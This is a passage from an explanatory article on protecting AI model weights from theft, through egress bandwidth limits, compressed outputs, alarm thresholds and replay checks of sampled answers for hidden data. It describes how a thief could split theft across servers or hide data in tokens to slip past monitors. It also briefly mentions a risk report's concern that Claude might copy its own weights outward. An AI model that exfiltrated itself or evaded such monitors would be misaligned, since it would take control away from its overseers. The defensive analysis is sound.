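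Greenblatt, who is not a security expert, estimated about a 25% chance that a lab could use this method to rule out theft over the network fairly cheaply, and about a 60% chance that compression and limits would at least be a useful line of defence. An intruder could still run the model inside the data centre without copying it, which Greenblatt considered a serious problem, though less harmful than theft.

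### Anthropic's controls

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" as one of more than 100 security measures. Most of these measures were standard practice elsewhere, but Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the bandwidth controls as more unusual and experimental.

Anthropic's controls limit the flow of data out of the systems that hold the weights, and security systems can block the traffic if unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. Only the limit guarantees a minimum time for copying the weights. Anthropic expected the limit to become low enough over time that even an intruder who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to copy the weights before being detected. It gave no figure for the limit, so outsiders can't calculate the minimum time, S/L.

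Setting up the controls also forced Anthropic to find out how data was leaving its internal systems, which helped its detection and response. A limit therefore gives a lab a practical reason to complete its list of the routes by which data can leave. Anthropic added that it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists egress controls first among ten notable protections for its weights. It claims only that they make copying "multi-terabyte model weights more time-consuming and detectable". The protections do not cover either state attackers with new methods of intrusion or insiders with access to systems that process the weights. The report also considers whether Claude Opus 4.6 might copy its own weights to an outside server. For that risk, Anthropic rates its weight security as only a weak mitigating factor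 and relies more on monitoring the model and on the lack of evidence that it has any such goal.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the next edition, lists the same ten controls. Anthropic attached caveats to six of them but redacted the details, so outsiders can't tell whether the egress limit is one of the six. The company acknowledged that neither it nor any other frontier developer could stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers with new methods. It also expected the incentive to steal weights to grow as it closed other ways of extracting a model's abilities, such as distillation.

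日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI has gone further and cut the training of its frontier models off from the internet, which amounts to a limit of zero on that route. A training run has no customers waiting for answers, so a very low limit is far less disruptive there than on a public service.

### The draft standard for SL5

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed public plan for a hard limit. It is a preliminary draft of requirements for RAND's highest security level, from a non-profit task force that wants labs to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. Its acknowledged contributors include OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security.

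The draft places the weights in "Weight Enclaves", which are isolated areas within a larger network that has no outside connection. Each enclave occupies a single building. Hardware at its edge caps the outgoing flow of data, so the cap should hold even if an intruder controls the software or nobody notices the attempted theft. The lab sets the cap according to the size of the model and the attackers it expects.

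Thiergart and colleagues assume that the model is much larger than the data that has to leave the enclave, and call for other controls if it isn't. To limit outbound data, they suggest that the lab remove the model's reasoning from its answers, combine results before sending them, or send out only a plan for an experiment and have less capable models carry it out. They also suggest moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave.

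The assumption is easier to meet here than on a public service, because the draft is mainly for a lab that is close to automating its own AI research, where most of a model's value comes from internal work. But the limit makes it hard to train one model across several sites, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that it could make such training infeasible, because any larger transfer has to travel on encrypted physical media. One speculative solution is to carry each day's updates between sites on storage devices.

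### How much compression gains

A lab that serves the public cannot limit outbound data to less than its customers need. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, tested how far compression could reduce that traffic. Two of the five researchers work at Anthropic. A blog post about the results, *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, assumes that OpenAI sends out about 1 terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about the same size. Under those assumptions, if the limit equals the legitimate traffic and a thief can use the full limit, stealing the model takes at least one day.

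The researchers compressed real conversations between users and chatbots with Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model. They also trained adapters, small sets of additional weights, for ten topics. The minimum times follow from dividing one day by the compression ratio:

| Method | Size after compression | Minimum time to theft |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 day |
| gzip, a standard program | 0.77 | 1.3 days |
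| Mistral-7B | 0.18 | 5.6 days |
| Mistral-7B with the right adapter | 0.09 | 11 days |

The blog post rounds the last two figures to 5 and 10 days. A lab would have to choose an adapter for each answer. An automatic method that used only the user's question did almost as well, with a ratio of 0.10. The ratios are relative to a plain list of tokens at about 15 bits each, which is close to the 2 bytes per token in the traffic estimate, so combining the ratios with that estimate is reasonable.

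These gains depend on the sender and receiver calculating exactly the same probabilities. Rinberg and colleagues warn that small numerical differences between machines can make the rest of an answer unreadable. The thief can also compress the file. If the 16-fold compression in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* worked on it, the 11 days would shrink to 17 hours.

Stronger compression changes the answer itself. When Claude Opus rewrote its solutions to competition mathematics problems as briefly as possible, the ratio fell to between 0.034 and 0.039, which would extend the minimum time to between 26 and 29 days. In the most extreme method, Claude Haiku, a smaller model, drafts an answer and asks Opus ten yes-or-no questions about it. Opus can work out the questions by simulating Haiku, so only its ten one-bit replies have to cross the boundary. This gives ratios of 0.0037 or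 less, which would extend the minimum time to at least 270 days.

Haiku then corrected 23–72% of its mistakes on easier tests and 7–38% on harder ones, counting only problems that Opus had solved. On the easier tests, Haiku did nearly as well when it answered its own questions. In the main tests, Opus also had the correct answers, which it would not have in real use. The blog post describes the method as not ready for production.

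The traffic estimate is rougher than the compression ratios. It starts from about 1 trillion tokens a day on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. At 2 bytes per token, that is 2 terabytes, but a footnote in the blog post gives 500 gigabytes. The footnote also assumes that half the tokens are output and that OpenAI produces four times as many as OpenRouter. Starting from 2 terabytes, those assumptions give 4 terabytes of output a day, and the minimum time without compression falls to six hours. If only 10% of tokens are output, as one commenter estimates, the total drops to 0.8 terabytes a day.

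The same commenter collected higher estimates. In October 2025, OpenAI was processing about 8.6 trillion tokens a day for customers who connect their own software to its models. If 10% were output, that is 1.7 terabytes a day, excluding ChatGPT. Elon Musk has put Grok 4 at 3 trillion parameters and Grok 5 at 6 trillion, so Grok 4 would take up 1.5 to 3 terabytes at 4 or 8 bits per parameter. The commenter concluded that a data centre sends out 1 to 10 terabytes of text a day and that a model takes up 1 to 10 terabytes. The blog post's author largely agreed. Across those ranges, the minimum time runs from 2.4 hours to 10 days without compression, and from about one day to 111 days at a ratio of 0.09.

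A limit on each data centre guarantees less if a thief can enter several of them. If ten data centres each allow 1 terabyte out a day, a thief who has compromised all ten can take a different part of the file from each, for a total of 10 terabytes a day.

All these figures are for text. If the earlier service with a million mixed-media users had a limit equal to its legitimate traffic, a thief could send out the whole 3.6-terabyte model in four and a half minutes. But a lab could generate images and speech on separate servers and apply the limit only to the servers that hold its most valuable model.

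Greenblatt hoped, more ambitiously, that everything a model writes in its lifetime might be smaller than the model. At 1 terabyte a day, half a year of text is about 180 times the size of a 1-terabyte model. With a compression ratio of 0.09, it is still 16 times the size. The compressed text would be about the same size as the model only at Greenblatt's optimistic 0.1 bits per token.

### Fast, intermediate and slow theft

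The discussion under the blog post divides thefts by speed:

- **Fast:** the theft ends before anyone can intervene. For example, a thief who controls 10,000 servers sends a ten-thousandth of the file from each.
- **Intermediate:** the theft takes days or weeks, so people have time to respond.
- **Slow:** the theft takes so long, perhaps two years, that newer models have made the stolen one unimportant.

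A hard limit on outbound data is meant to rule out fast theft. Monitoring and response then have to slow the remaining thefts enough that they are no longer worthwhile.

Open-weight models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, so making a theft take 120 days may be enough against some thieves. If the theft would take 11 days at the full outbound limit, monitoring would have to keep the thief to about 9% of that limit to stretch it to 120 days.

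One reader objected that a thief who used the whole limit would leave no room for customers, and that someone would surely notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. The reader argued that the risk depends on how much spare capacity the limit allows and how long a thief can keep up an obvious attack before being stopped.

The author agreed that people would notice, and replied that the limit is a backstop that gives them time to act. The calculation is also easy to adapt. If the thief can use only a share f of the limit, the theft takes

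t = S/(fL),

so a thief who can use only a tenth of it needs ten times as long. The author also valued the simplicity of a limit. Enforcing one should take fewer than 200 lines of code, or just a sufficiently slow wire, so engineers can check that it works.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends another rule that would reduce f. Under this rule, the server sends a message only in reply to a request from outside, so a thief who wants to use more of the limit has to generate more requests, which the lab can count.

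### Headroom, alarms and response time

A lab with an egress limit still has to decide how much room to leave for peaks in demand, how far below the limit to set the alarm, and how quickly to respond.

Suppose that a lab's compressed answers come to 90 gigabytes a day, or 3.75 an hour, with a standard deviation (σ) of 0.75 gigabytes an hour. If demand follows a normal curve and the limit is hσ above the mean, the average excess demand per hour is

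σ[φ(h) − h(1 − Φ(h))].

For a 1-terabyte file, the results are:

| Limit | Hours with too much demand | Share of output over the limit | Minimum time to theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 50% | 8% | 11.1 days |
| Mean + 1σ | 16% | 1.7% | 9.3 days |
| Mean + 2σ | 2.3% | 0.17% | 7.9 days |
| Mean + 3σ | 0.135% | 0.008% | 6.9 days |

Raising the limit from 2σ to 3σ above the mean cuts the normal traffic that exceeds it by a factor of 22, but shortens the minimum time needed to steal the weights by only an eighth. For an alarm on a single link, the same change let the thief take 12 times as much. A lab therefore doesn't need to set its limit as precisely as its alarm threshold.

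A constant limit has to be high enough for daily peaks in demand. If demand rises and falls smoothly and peaks at twice its average, the limit has to be 180 gigabytes a day, and the minimum time for a theft falls to 5.6 days. The blog post's author suggests token bucket rate limiting, which allows short bursts but caps the total over a longer period. An allowance builds up at a steady rate r, to a maximum of B, and sending data uses it up, so at most B + rt can leave in time t.

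In this example, a rate of 100 gigabytes a day and a maximum of 50 gigabytes would cover the daily peaks and raise the minimum time for a theft to 9.5 days. A thief who takes only spare capacity, so that customers notice nothing, would need about 97 days, compared with 11 under the constant limit. But if average demand grows by more than 11%, the lab has to raise the rate or turn customers away.

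Such limits would hardly affect the thief in the earlier games, because the best speed against an alarm was only 0.3σ to 0.5σ per window. Compression does help against this thief, because reducing all legitimate traffic to 9% of its size reduces σ by the same proportion. If all the legitimate traffic in the earlier example were text, compression would reduce σ from half a terabyte an hour to 45 gigabytes an hour. The chance of stealing the whole 3.6-terabyte model past a 3σ alarm would then fall from 92% to 40%. With a 2.5σ alarm, it would fall from 72% to about 3%.

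A limit matters more against a thief who ignores the alarm and tries to finish before anyone responds. Let w be the length of a window and τ the time from the alarm to the end of the theft. If the alarm sounds after the first window, this thief gets at most L(w + τ), so the whole file is safe if

L(w + τ) < S.

Suppose the thief has compressed the 1-terabyte file 16-fold, to 62.5 gigabytes, and windows last an hour. With a response time of 2.5 hours, as in OpenAI's September incident, any limit below about 18 gigabytes an hour, nearly five times the average traffic in this example, would protect the file. If nobody acted on an alarm for a 60-hour weekend, the limit would have to be about 1 gigabyte an hour, which is too low for the service to run.

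At a limit of 6 gigabytes an hour, 58 megabytes could leave during the 35 seconds that OpenAI's central system needs to halt a model's output, while 15 gigabytes could leave during a 2.5-hour decision about whether to halt it. A lab with a low limit therefore gains more from deciding faster than from halting output faster.

If every stolen byte has value, the best alarm threshold also depends on response time. At 6 gigabytes an hour, a thief who ignores the alarm can take up to 21 gigabytes, or 28σ, before a 2.5-hour response ends the theft. The thief can fall back on this option, as on the unlisted route in the previous section, so lowering the threshold below about 2.6σ only adds false alarms. If staff can respond in half an hour, the thief gets up to 12σ this way, and thresholds down to about 2.2σ become useful.

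These calculations hold only if the lab keeps the limit in place when it becomes inconvenient. A lab that is turning customers away on the day of a product launch may want to raise the limit, and a thief with many customer accounts could add to the pressure by creating demand. A limit built into hardware is harder to raise on impulse. It also makes the lab's commitment believable, and the lab doesn't need to keep it secret, because a thief who knows the limit still can't exceed it.

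## Bounding what permitted answers can carry

Alarm thresholds and egress limits both apply to the amount of data that leaves. A thief who controls the server that writes a model's answers could hide stolen data in answers of normal length without changing that amount. The speed v in the earlier formulas for traffic alarms would then be zero, so the alarm would sound no more often than usual. An egress limit would still cap the total, but it has to let the answers through.

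If a model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 200,000, a token can carry up to log₂ 200,000, or 17.6 bits. A server that used all of this capacity would send gibberish, which even a simple filter would catch. Ordinary text can hide fewer bits per token, but a large service sends so much text that a small share of it could be enough to smuggle out the weights.

### Replaying a sample of answers

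In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues propose checking the answers. Their method works because a model's choice of words can largely be reproduced. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the server picks one using random numbers determined by a starting value called the seed. A second server with the same model, question and seed should therefore pick the same tokens, and in practice more than 98% of them match.

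The rest differ mainly because computers round their results, so the order of additions matters. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Servers add numbers in different orders depending on their hardware and how busy they are, and this occasionally changes a token.

The check has four steps:

1. A trusted system logs every question, answer and seed.
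2. An isolated server picks a random sample of the logged answers.
3. For each position in an answer, it gives the model the preceding text and works out which token the seed should have produced.
4. It estimates how likely an honest server was to produce the logged token, allowing for rounding, and flags the token if the likelihood is below a threshold.

Because step 3 uses the logged text, one harmless mismatch does not affect the rest of the comparison. The model can also process a complete answer in one pass, which for short texts takes a third to a fifth of the computation needed to generate it.

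### Counting the answers that pass

Rinberg and colleagues define security through a game. A program inside the data centre receives n random bits, which stand for the weights, and writes an answer of limited length. The monitor examines the answer and the seed. If it flags the answer, the thief loses. Otherwise an accomplice outside reads the answer, and the thief wins if the accomplice names all n bits correctly.

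Two numbers describe a monitor. The false-alarm rate, α, is the highest probability that it flags an honest answer. The other, ε, is the most by which any thief's chance of winning can exceed 2⁻ⁿ, the chance that a blind guess wins, and it depends on how much information can pass without a flag.

The paper's Theorem 5.1 limits ε by counting. Suppose that, in a three-token answer, the monitor accepts one token at the first position, two at the second and four at the third. Then 1 × 2 × 4 = 8 different answers pass, and an unflagged answer can carry at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A secret of ten bits has 1,024 possible values, but only eight answers are available to represent them. The thief wins at most 8 times in 1,024, compared with once for a blind guess, so ε is at most 7/1,024. If N answers pass, the general limit is

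ε ≤ (N − 1)/2ⁿ.

The lab can put an upper limit on N without listing all N answers. If the monitor accepts only answers that an honest server would produce with a probability of at least one in a million, at most a million answers can pass, because their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1.

The theorem also gives a formula for α, but it has no practical use. The formula gives a value below 100% only when the monitor is so permissive that the limit on leakage exceeds the full capacity of the text. A lab therefore has to measure its false alarms on honest traffic.

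A thief whose accomplice does not know the seed faces a tighter limit. Rounding leaves a choice at only about 2% of positions, usually between two tokens. If the thief also lacks the time to search for answers with unusually many such positions, the limit is about 0.02 bits per token.

Another theorem covers a server that must get random numbers from a trusted machine one token at a time. The limit should be even stricter here, but with the same figures the printed formula gives 0.86 bits per token. The formula seems to count every token outside the thief's control as wrong, although half of them would be right by chance. Correcting this lowers the limit to about 0.0003 bits per token.

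### The measured limit

Rinberg and colleagues tested four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. They generated up to 500 tokens for each of 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations.

The likelihood score alone was unreliable because about 0.1% of honest tokens on the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model received the worst possible score. The researchers therefore added a second test, based on how highly the model ranked the token before the random numbers were used. A token with a low score is "suspicious" if it ranks near the top and "dangerous" if it does not. With the cutoff at about rank eight, a suspicious token can carry at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

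On the same Qwen model, the two tests together left a thief less than 0.5% of the text's full capacity, which would slow a theft by a factor of more than 200. If a service sends out 1 terabyte of text a day, a thief could take out at most 5 gigabytes a day. Stealing the 3.6-terabyte model would then take at least 720 days instead of 3.6, or at least 45 days if the thief can compress it 16-fold.

The factor of 200 assumes that the thief could send gibberish if answers were not replayed. In the compression tests in the previous section, ordinary answers shrank to as little as 9% of their original size. If the text had to look normal, hidden data could take up roughly that share of it at most, so replaying answers slows this more realistic thief by a factor of at most about 18.

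### How often honest answers look wrong

The abstract gives a false-alarm rate below 0.01%, while the discussion calls it only "minimal". The rate applies to individual tokens and counts only dangerous ones. The main results allow up to 0.5% of tokens to be suspicious as well. If errors fall independently, these small rates add up quickly over an answer of 500 tokens:

| Tokens that raise an alarm | Share of honest tokens | Honest answers with at least one |
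|---|---|---|
| Dangerous only | 0.01% | 5% |
| Dangerous or suspicious | 0.5% | 92% |

At 2 bytes per token, 1 terabyte is 500 billion tokens. Even if the lab replays only one answer in 10,000, it will find about 5,000 dangerous tokens a day in honest traffic.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested an alarm that sounds at the first dangerous token. Honest answers set it off in 98–100% of trials of 250 answers each. A thief who did not know the seed never set it off, because that thief's answers contained suspicious tokens but no dangerous ones. They estimate that those answers could carry 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token, compared with about 0.08 bits for 0.5% of the full capacity.

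The 0.5% limit therefore seems to depend on the lab acting when suspicious tokens become too frequent. If the lab ignored them, up to eight tokens could pass at every position, and the limit would be 3 bits per token.

Some alerts will be useful even when there is no thief, because a lab that investigates a mismatch may find an ordinary fault. *Verifying LLM Inference* shares its scoring method with *DiFR* (2025), which reports that 300 tokens are enough to tell almost perfectly whether a server is running a model with its parameters compressed to 4 bits.

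### Adding up weak evidence

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues propose a monitor that combines evidence across answers. It checks for mismatches at positions where the seed clearly favoured one token, because rounding rarely changes the token there.

Suppose at most 10% of honest answers contain such a mismatch. The monitor starts with an evidence score of 1. It multiplies the score by 4 after each answer with a mismatch and by 2/3 after each answer without one. For honest traffic, the average multiplier is at most 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1, so the score does not grow on average, and its probability of ever reaching 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitor runs. If a theft raises the share of answers with a mismatch to 40%, the score typically reaches 200 after about 17 answers.

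The real monitor averages seven such scores and adjusts the multipliers as it runs. The probability that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 1%, including the risk of a mistake in measuring honest traffic. A CUSUM test, by contrast, raises false alarms at a steady rate.

In 1,000 trials for each of four models, the monitor detected every theft by a thief without the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers. It raised no false alarms. A thief who knows the seed can make deviations look more like rounding, and the results then depended on how noisy the model was:

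| Model | Honest tokens that mismatch | Hidden data, bits per token | Thefts detected within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 0.047 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 0.030 | 0% |

The last two are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network. The researchers hypothesize that a tiny rounding error may change which parts are used. At 0.03 bits per token, a thief using all the output of a service that sends 1 terabyte a day could steal about 1.9 gigabytes a day. Stealing the 3.6-terabyte model would take about five years, or about four months if it were first compressed 16-fold.

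More data on honest traffic would lower the mismatch rates the monitor has to allow for. The researchers measured these rates on only 125 answers per model. If 10 of the 125 contain a given kind of mismatch, the monitor has to allow for a true rate of up to 19%. If 1,000 of 12,500 did, which is the same share, it would have to allow for only 8.8%.

The monitor would also react slowly to a theft that starts late, because it sets its multipliers from the average of all earlier answers. Suppose the true honest rate is 8%, the monitor allows for 10%, and a theft raises the rate to 40%. If the theft began after 100,000 honest answers, the average would pass 10% and the score would begin to grow only after nearly 7,000 more answers. A lab could reduce this delay by setting the multipliers from recent answers only. The false-alarm guarantee would still hold, because it requires only that the monitor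 choose each multiplier before seeing the next answer.

### Which totals to watch

Rinberg and colleagues decline to recommend a rule for combining suspicion across users or machines. They argue that no rule is right for every attacker, because the lab does not know how a thief will divide the stolen data.

Suppose a lab checks 10 million tokens a day, spread evenly over 1,000 servers and 10,000 customers, and 0.5% of honest tokens are suspicious. A theft adds 50 suspicious tokens a day. The table shows how much this raises each total, in standard deviations:

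| Where the extra tokens appear | Each affected server | Each affected customer | Whole service |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server, 50 customers | 7σ | 0.4σ | 0.2σ |
| 50 servers, one customer | 0.1σ | 22σ | 0.2σ |

A lab would miss the second theft if it monitored only its servers, the first if it monitored only its customers, and both if it monitored only the total for the whole service.

Researchers who study hidden messages in images have worked on the same problem for years. In *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, Ker considers a suspect who may be hiding data in a large collection of pictures and an investigator whose detector is often wrong. If the investigator counts the pictures that look suspicious, the suspect does best to concentrate the data in a few of them. If the investigator averages the scores, it makes no difference how the suspect divides the data. *CNN-based Steganalysis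 and Parametric Adversarial Embedding* (2019) describes other work that treats the problem as a game in which each side anticipates the other's choice.

A lab can also keep a separate evidence score for every server, every customer and the whole service, 11,001 in all, and raise an alarm when their average reaches 200. To set off the alarm by itself, a single score may have to reach 11,001 times 200. Because each new piece of evidence multiplies the score, this takes less than three times as long as reaching 200. The method protects only against thefts that stand out in a grouping the lab has thought to score.

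### A guarantee instead of a prediction

Some earlier games also offer guarantees. The random thresholds of Durkota and colleagues limit how much a thief can expect to steal at any speed, but only on the routes in the model. The counting argument covers every way of hiding data in an answer's words, including methods nobody has invented, because each must produce an answer that the monitor accepts. To apply it, the lab does not need to know what the thief wants, how much a penalty would hurt the thief or how often anyone attempts a theft.

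A stricter likelihood threshold lets fewer tokens pass, which reduces leakage but flags more honest tokens. Someone still has to decide how many of these false alarms to accept.

One way to choose the limit is to start from how long a theft should take. Suppose the 3.6-terabyte model loses most of its value to a thief after 120 days. The service that sends 1 terabyte a day can then let through 30 gigabytes a day, or 3% of its full capacity. If the thief can compress the model 16-fold, the limit falls to 1.9 gigabytes a day, or 0.19%. The lab must then accept the false-alarm rate that comes with that limit or decide that the protection is not worth it, depending on the costs of theft and false alarms, as in the earlier games.

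The guarantee may also lead a lab to spend too much. It allows for an accomplice who can reproduce the model's probabilities exactly, and Rinberg and colleagues expect real thieves to get much less through. Predicting what a likely thief would do could justify a looser and cheaper monitor, but the prediction would fail if the thief turned out to be more capable.

In the game, a flag is assumed to always defeat the thief, but in practice staff might dismiss the flag, or the answer might go out before anyone checks it. A lab could make the assumption true by holding back every answer until the verifier has approved it and regenerating those that fail. Staff would not have to investigate each false alarm, but the lab would need to replay all its traffic, and customers would wait longer for their answers.

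### What the thief must not control

The limit applies only to the words of an answer. A compromised server could also send information through the timing of messages or the technical data around them. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, note that a chatbot service typically adds about 200 bytes of such data to each token it streams, roughly 100 times the size of the token itself. They propose a gateway that rewrites message headers, evens out the timing and records a fingerprint of all content for later checks. The design is meant for verifying international agreements on AI, and they estimate that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

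The logs have to match what customers receive. If a thief can send one answer and log another, the verifier will approve text that was never sent. The verifier also has to be protected from the thief. Rinberg and colleagues suggest isolating it, limiting its output to little more than its verdicts and, if necessary, running it on code from before the intrusion.

The thief must not know which answers the lab will check. If 1% of answers carry stolen data, a random sample of 460 contains at least one of them with 99% probability. But a thief who can predict the sample may put the data only in answers outside it. The seeds must also come from a trusted source, because a thief who can choose them can influence the answers without causing any mismatch.

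These conditions are hard to meet for a lab that has lost control of its main servers, but they are still easier than securing all those servers, because the verifier can be small and slow. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that one verification chip for every 200,000 chips serving customers would be enough to detect a theft with near certainty.

### Removing the noise

If honest servers always gave exactly the same answer, only that answer would pass, so it could carry log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Rounding would also cause no false alarms.

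In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that most of the noise is predictable. Two widely used programs for running models gave bit-for-bit identical results when the hardware, software and number of requests processed together stayed the same. The only true randomness came from certain routines for compressed models, which add numbers in whatever order they arrive. Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that exactly reproduced the calculations of several types of Nvidia chip, including a complete pass through a 4-billion-parameter model.

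Most of the information needed for an exact replay rarely changes, but the number of requests processed together does, so the server would have to record it at every step. Recording it adds almost no overhead. The alternative is to make results independent of that number. Cankaya cites an earlier attempt that reduced output by about 20%, although the Chinese lab DeepSeek reports a much smaller loss with its own software. Gond, Kamath and colleagues point out in *LLM-42* that such methods slow down all of a server's work, even if only some of it has to be reproducible.

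Exact replay still needs trusted logs, a trusted verifier and a reliable record of the number of requests. If a thief could claim any number from 1 to 256 after the fact, the monitor would have to accept every answer that could result from any of those numbers.
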